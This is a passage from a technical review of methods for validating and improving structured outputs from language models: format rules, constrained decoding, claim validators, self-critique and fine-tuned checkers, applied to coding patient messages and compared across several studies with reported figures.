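The rewritten prompts performed much better than constrained decoding, which took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as an unformatted answer. The comparison put constrained decoding at a disadvantage, though, because neither constrained condition included instructions about the format. Under constrained decoding alone, more than half of Gemma's outputs were exact duplicates, which suggests a serious problem with generation.

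Gemma scored zero with the short prompt because it wrapped every answer in backticks. A more forgiving parser recovered the right answer 88.4% of the time, slightly more often than the rewritten prompt did. For this failure, a line of code would have worked about as well as three rounds of prompt writing by a much larger model.

On harder problems, a rule in the prompt prevented some invalid outputs that a validator could only have rejected. The short prompt let Llama write formulas in LaTeX, which uses many backslashes, and these often break JSON. One rewritten prompt asked for plain text instead, such as "3/4" and "sqrt(5)". The share of valid outputs rose from 47.4% to 77.9%, and the share both valid and correct rose from 8.5% to 39.0%.

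### Checking a list of declared claims

Evidence checks can go beyond searching for a quotation. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, had models explain why an optimisation program had recommended certain credit cards. Along with the prose, the model listed its claims and declared the type of each claim, the evidence it cited and the names and numbers it used. Code then ran four tests:

1. Does each cited piece of evidence exist?
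2. Is each name on the list of allowed names?
3. Does each number exactly match one in the program's output?
4. Does the claim cite the kind of evidence that its type requires?

The fourth test resembles the check on Codes and Sub-codes. For instance, a claim that one card beats another must cite a comparison of cards. The tests took a median of about 9 microseconds for an explanation with 14 claims, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

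If any claims failed, the model received the errors and had one chance to repair its list. The program then kept only the claims that passed.

| Model | Claims that passed (%) | Passing claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7 → 28.0 | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1 → 41.3 | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1 → 54.3 | 7.15 → 6.67 |

After the repair, a slightly higher share of the two larger models' claims passed, but the models delivered fewer claims. A rising pass rate can hide a loss of useful content, just as higher precision can hide lower recall. Almost all the remaining failures were of the fourth type. One repair reduced Claude Sonnet's count from 985 to 841, and a second brought no clear gain. Although the program identified these errors exactly, they were much harder to repair than the formatting errors in Verma's study. None of the three models is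 both small and open, so the repair rates may not apply to small open models.

According to Gupta, the main limit is that the program checks only the declared fields, not the prose. In one case, three human raters rejected a claim containing an unsupported phrase, but the program passed it because the model had declared nothing to check. The program also wrongly rejected 2400.0 where the source had 2400.00, an error it could have avoided by comparing the values as numbers.

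A patient-message record has no accompanying prose, but the validator can similarly miss omissions in it. If a patient writes that they have run out of pills and need a prescription, and the model returns only the request, the validator can pass the record and will not detect the missing information.

### Forcing a self-critique into a schema

A second-call self-check needs a verdict that a program can act on, so a developer might put the critique into a schema too. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on questions that require combining facts from several passages. After a wrong answer, the model diagnosed its mistake and tried again, up to five attempts in all. It wrote the diagnosis freely in one condition, while in the other, constrained decoding made it choose one of five error types and write a rule for correcting the error.

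Accuracy on 100 questions was 50% with free critiques and 38% with structured ones. The structured version missed 23 questions that the free version had solved and solved 11 that the free version had missed, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.059). The drop is also harder to interpret because Zhou chose the questions based on how the free version had performed on them. Questions solved partly by luck in that first run would tend to be missed in any second run.

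In 96 of 100 cases the model first diagnosed a "formatting mismatch", and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis in every attempt. Zhou calls this structure snowballing and attributes it to the effort of satisfying the schema. But formatting was sometimes the real problem. For one question the reference answer was "three centuries", and the program rejected "Three". The structured critique included an instruction to write "Three centuries", which worked. In the free critique, the model recognised that "Three" was essentially right, and it repeated the answer unchanged.

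The schema guaranteed that the diagnosis came from the list, but not that it was correct. The system also used the reference answers to tell the model when it was wrong, an advantage that a real self-check lacks. Here too, it seems sensible to follow Ray's advice and let the model write its critique before asking for the verdict in a fixed form.

### Which errors need a judgement of meaning

Code can detect four of the five kinds of error in a patient-message record, but detecting an error is often easier than repairing it.

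| Error | What code can do | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | Remove wrapping, repair small faults, ask again | Nothing, unless content is missing |
| Label not on the list | Reject or prevent it | Which label fits |
| Sub-code under the wrong Code | Reject or prevent it | Which of the two is wrong |
| Quotation not in the text | Reject it or find the nearest passage | Whether the passage supports the label |
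| Valid, well quoted, wrong | Nothing in general | The whole decision |

The third row shows how a repair can remove the only correct label. If the model pairs `InfoGive` with `Seeking Approval`, a program that always keeps the Code will replace the Sub-code with one that `InfoGive` permits. The new pair is valid, but both labels are now wrong. Sending the record back to the model, or marking it for a person to review, keeps the conflict visible.

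A self-check by the model is therefore worth including mainly for the decisions in the right-hand column. Asking the model whether the JSON parses or whether a label is on the list wastes part of the prompt, because code can check both perfectly. If code validates the output first, the model's check can be limited to questions such as whether "I need my prescription sent to the pharmacy" is a request for approval.

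With open models, a program can also check token probabilities. *Valid JSON, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a program that writes "abstain" when a model's two most likely values for a field have nearly equal probabilities. This raised precision for Qwen2.5 models, with mixed effects on recall. The check can catch a label that was only slightly more likely than the alternative, but it will still pass a wrong label that had a much higher probability than any other.

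### The case for keeping the gate

Three of the six items in *STaR-DRO*'s in-pass gate duplicate checks made by a validator, but there is still a reasonable case for running both. A validator acts after the model has made a mistake, and each retry requires another call. If 15% of the 1,933 test sentences needed one retry, that would add 290 calls. A gate that cut the share to 10% would avoid about 97 of them. In a system without retries, the gate would keep some records that would otherwise be dropped. The gate adds little computation by comparison, because it comes before the patient's message and the server can often process it once and reuse the result.

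Verma's results give some support to stating the rules in advance. The prompt described all four rules about agreement between fields, and none of the 2,875 outputs that reached the last stage of validation broke them. The four failures at that stage all broke the one rule that the prompt had left out. Three of these failures came from a single answer by GPT-4o mini, which kept failing although each error message gave the required pattern.

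Verma also tested stricter prompts while keeping the validator running. Haiku's failure rate per attempt was 64.9% with the original prompt, 52.4% with more forceful format rules and 50.0% with examples of right and wrong formatting. The questions differed between conditions, so the prompts may not have caused the whole difference. Much of the difference was in the use of backticks, which code can remove without a change to the prompt.

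The strongest reason to keep the gate is that the other half of its checklist concerns meaning, which a validator can't test. If the gate makes the model more likely to choose Seeking Approval for the flecainide request, it improves records that would otherwise be wrong but pass every program check.

None of these studies compares an in-pass gate with a validator on the same task. Galeone and colleagues come closest. They compare format rules in the prompt with constrained decoding, but their rewritten prompts don't ask the model to verify anything. Their results would justify keeping clear format rules in the prompt. They don't show that wording those rules as a final check adds any benefit.

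## Fine-tuned small models: what remains for a check to do

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with completed records. It adjusts the model's weights so that the correct token at each point in a record becomes more likely. For a record of n tokens, training tries to reduce

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Fodeh and colleagues leave the prompt's tokens out of this sum, so the model learns to write records and not instructions. They also freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. One GPU was enough for every model except the 70B.

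The training records contain only JSON, so even with the fuller, six-module prompt, each example trains the model to produce the record directly from the checklist and the message, without writing out any checks.

### Patient messages after training

The training set has 1,268 sentences from 448 messages. The table gives F1 for models fine-tuned with the baseline prompt and then with the fuller prompt.

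| Model | Code F1 | Sub-code F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 66.54 → 77.86 | 53.13 → 63.21 | 90.23 → 91.23 |
| Llama 3B | 75.08 → 78.85 | 60.50 → 64.90 | 91.05 → 91.46 |
| Llama 8B | 75.77 → 78.61 | 65.60 → 66.52 | 90.99 → 91.43 |
| Llama 70B | 78.98 → 79.24 | 67.38 → 67.78 | 90.36 → 92.38 |

After fine-tuning, span F1 is above 90 at every model size with either prompt. Llama 1B had scored 10.31 with the baseline prompt before training. The 8B model had scored zero on both kinds of label with that prompt, and it now reaches 75.77 and 65.60 without a quality gate. Training also made the choice of label names almost irrelevant. With short codes in angle brackets, the 8B model's Sub-code F1 rose from 0 to 66.87, which is about the same as its score with descriptive names.

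Most of the format errors are therefore gone, and probably most of the quotation errors too. A program should still search for each quotation, because the Span score allows small changes and White and Shimorina found such changes even after fine-tuning.

The remaining errors are mostly in the labels. Even with the fuller prompt, more than a third of the predicted Sub-codes are wrong at 1B, 3B and 8B. Some of these labels are open to dispute, since agreement between the annotators rose only from a kappa of 0.67 in the first batch to 0.76 in the last.

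The fuller prompt added 11.32 points of Code F1 at 1B, 3.77 at 3B, 2.84 at 8B and 0.26 at 70B, where the difference is too small to mean much. Fodeh and colleagues suggest that larger models can make up for vaguer instructions. The comparison again changes the whole prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of the checks alone.

Before training, the fuller prompt mostly made models predict less. After training, it raised Code recall by 14.8 points at 1B and by more than five at 3B and 8B, with smaller gains in precision. The 1B model went from 0.97 predicted Codes per reference Code to 1.06. A checklist that mainly gives reasons to withhold records would probably lower that number. The rules for similar labels and for message direction seem a more likely cause of the gains, because they give a small model information it would otherwise have to infer from 1,268 sentences. Fine-tuning the 1B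 model with and without the gate would test this directly and need only one GPU.

*STaR-DRO* addresses the remaining label errors by changing the training. The method it is named after gives extra weight to Codes that are persistently hard for the model, which raised Code F1 by 1.1 to 2.2 points at 3B, 8B and 70B. The paper reports an improvement at all four sizes, but the 1B model's Code F1 fell slightly, from 77.86 to 77.78.

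### What a second call could still add

After training with the fuller prompt, the 8B model makes about 0.40 wrong Sub-code predictions and 0.26 wrong Code predictions per reference label. A self-check that accepts 90% of the right labels and 50% of the wrong ones, like the lenient check in the earlier filter example, would raise Sub-code F1 from 66.5 to 68.7 and leave Code F1 almost unchanged, at 78.7. The same check gained over four points in the earlier example because there were more errors to remove.

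Even those rates may be hard to reach. Fine-tuning trained the model to reply with records, so it may be bad at answering yes-or-no questions. A developer can switch the adapter off and ask the original model, but its Sub-code F1 was 38.26, and it would be checking the output of a model that annotates much better. The other option is to train a model to reason or to check.

### Training a model to reason before it answers

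Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, trained Qwen3 models to explain which names they see in a text, and why, before listing them. They built the training data and the model in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, relabelled sentences from an existing collection and wrote out its reasoning.
2. The researchers discarded badly formed lists and any example whose reasoning didn't justify every name.
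3. Qwen3 32B scored the remaining reasoning from 0 to 10, and a threshold of 9 left 45,787 examples for fine-tuning.
4. Reinforcement learning followed on 4,703 more examples. The model wrote several answers to each, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score depended mainly on F1, with a small bonus for valid output.

The trained 8B model averaged an F1 of 72.4 across seven test sets. Qwen3 8B, which also reasons, scored 65.4 with prompting alone. The trained 1.7B model scored 65.1, so training made up for a large difference in size.

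It is tempting to credit the reasoning for this, but tests on the 1.7B model point mostly to the new labels.

| Training of Qwen3 1.7B | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9 |
| Original labels | 40.3 |
| New labels, no reasoning | 60.6 |
| New labels with reasoning | 63.0 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 65.1 |

Replacing the labels added 20.3 points, and including the reasoning added 2.4. Reinforcement learning added the last 2.1 points, but that gain may not depend on reasoning, since Huang and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning on a model that answers directly. The reinforcement learning examples also came from a collection that includes training data for two of the seven test sets.

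Still, 2.4 points is a fairly clean estimate of what written reasoning adds when a model has learned to produce it, since the labels are the same in both conditions. The reasoning slows output, which the paper lists as its main limitation. Because the reasoning comes before the answer, the experiment doesn't test whether the model can find errors in a finished list.

### Training a model to judge evidence

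*LLMSR@XLLM25* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system in a competition whose task was closer to checking. Each system was given a logic puzzle and a model's written solution. It had to extract the puzzle's conditions, the solution's statements and the evidence for each statement, then decide whether the evidence was sufficient. In one example, the statement is that a rule about student G going to the UK doesn't apply, and the evidence is that G is going to the US. Entrants could build only on Llama 3 8B, and the organisers supplied 24 annotated examples.

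The team split the work among four fine-tuned copies of the model and used an early version of the system to label more puzzles as training data. For extracting statements, the team then used reinforcement learning with rules that code can test. For example, a statement must appear in the solution, have between 4 and 50 words, and not repeat a condition of the puzzle. Breaking a rule lowered the reward, and only an exact match with the expected answer earned a positive one. This raised the score for statements from 46.81 to 55.07. The rules resemble those of a program validator, but applying them during training can reduce the errors that need a retry later.

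DeepSeek V3 wrote short critiques of statements and their evidence, and the team trained Llama to write a critique before giving its final verdict. The score for complete results, in which the statement, evidence and verdict are all correct, rose from 4.68 to 17.09. With the organisers' method, which only showed Llama examples in the prompt, it scored 10.32.

The jump from 4.68 exaggerates the benefit. Dividing the complete score by the evidence score roughly estimates how often the verdict was right when the extraction was right. This estimate was 21% before the critique training, worse than guessing, so the earlier verdicts must have been heavily one-sided or often unusable. It is 57% for the prompted model and 76% for the final system. The final system also ran its checker 31 times on each pair, and Xing and colleagues don't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of training.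 On the patient-message test set, 31 checks for each of about 2,700 records would take almost 84,000 calls.

### Checkers trained on planted errors

In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained 8B models to compare a summary with its source. Large models first summarised news and encyclopaedia articles and found the source sentences behind each claim. Three models voted on whether the support was sufficient, and the strongest of the three rewrote any sentence that failed. A large model then inserted an error of a chosen type and recorded the reason and the correction. In one case it changed the construction date of a column in Munich from 1638 to 1714.

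The resulting 15,660 examples train the model to check a summary sentence by sentence in a fixed way. For each sentence, it quotes the evidence, marks whether the sentence is supported, and gives the error type, a reason and a correction. People who reviewed 100 examples found no problem in 78 of them. Most of the faults were in the summaries or the quoted evidence, not in the planted errors.

The next table shows results on 519 new summaries. Accuracy is the average over six error types and the error-free summaries. The prompted models had the same output format and one worked example.

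| Model | Outputs that parsed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 → 92.9 | 23.8 → 90.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6 → 94.6 | 50.5 → 92.3 |

GPT-4o had the best score of the prompted models, 64.7%. Llama's improvement combines better formatting with better judgement. Its baseline is uncertain because the paper gives both 17.66% and 27.69% for the same test without an example in the prompt. With an example, the prompted Llama supposedly recognised 88% of the correct summaries although only 24% of its outputs parsed, so many unreadable outputs were probably scored as "no error". Qwen is a better guide to changes in judgement because most of its outputs parsed before training.

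The trained Qwen accepted 88% of the correct summaries and about 1% of the faulty ones. No self-check in the earlier experiments performed nearly as well, but the test errors came from the same nine recipes as the training errors. When a different model, DeepSeek V3.2, planted the errors, average accuracy fell to 81.5%.

Tests from other sources are more informative, and one comparison bears directly on verification prompts. Bai and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained Qwen3 8B, which they asked first for a plain verdict and then to follow the full checking procedure, with a worked example. The figures are balanced accuracy for FRANK, a set of machine-written summaries with human-marked errors, and macro F1 for the rest.

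| Test | Plain verdict | Procedure in prompt | Trained on procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 72.3 | 71.0 | 80.8 |
| ClaimVerify | 67.4 | 66.1 | 89.6 |
| ExpertQA | 60.1 | 55.6 | 75.7 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 74.8 | 78.4 | 88.0 |
| REVEAL | 86.2 | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| MediaSum | 76.9 | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| MeetingBank | 76.1 | 74.2 | 78.5 |

Describing the procedure in the prompt lowered the score on five of the seven tests. Training on it raised the score on all seven, though by only two to four points on three of them. So a small model that gains nothing from a checking prompt may still be able to learn to check. But success after training on thousands of examples is no evidence that the same model will check its work when a prompt tells it to.

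The form of the training examples mattered too. Llama reached 20.6% when it learned to give only the error type, and 37.0% when it also wrote a justification and correction. Adding quoted evidence raised this to 61.2%, and working sentence by sentence raised it to 90.9%. On names, by contrast, most of the gain came from better labels. A likely reason for the difference is that checking a long summary requires many separate comparisons with the source, while finding names in a sentence requires few. Patient messages are short, so in this respect they are probably more like the sentences with names.

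These checkers also judged text from other models. None of the three projects tested whether a trained model can catch errors in its own records.

### Labelled data or extra calls

A trained checker is cheap to run. Bai and colleagues put the cost of the Qwen version at $4.40 for all 519 summaries, or less than a cent each, and its running time at 38 seconds per summary. At that rate, half a million texts a year would take about 5,300 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,200. Short reviews or messages should take much less.

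Labelling takes more work at the start than adding a second call. If two annotators each spent five minutes on each of the 448 training messages, they would need about 75 hours in total, plus meetings to settle disagreements. Fine-tuning on the labels raised the 8B model's Sub-code F1 from 38.26 to 66.52 with the fuller prompt. In the more credible experiments on small open models, a second call mostly added between one and four points, although on other tasks.

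A team that adds a second call to check records still needs labels, because without them it can't measure how many right and wrong records the check accepts. Once it has labelled a few hundred messages, it could use some for training and keep the rest for testing. The first labels may help the most. On a standard set of news texts, Huang and colleagues' 8B model scored 79.0 without any of that set's training data, 87.1 with 1% of it and 92.9 with 10%.

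Synthetic data can reduce annotators' work, but all three projects that trained reasoning or checking relied on much larger models to write some of the data. A hospital that can't send messages to an outside service would need to run such a model itself or start from public texts, as Bai and colleagues did. Public texts can teach a model how to compare a claim with its source, but not when a request counts as Seeking Approval.

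Prompts keep an advantage when the labels change often. If the hospital adds a Code or changes the boundary between two Sub-codes, someone can edit the definitions in the prompt in minutes, while a fine-tuned model needs new or corrected examples and another round of training.
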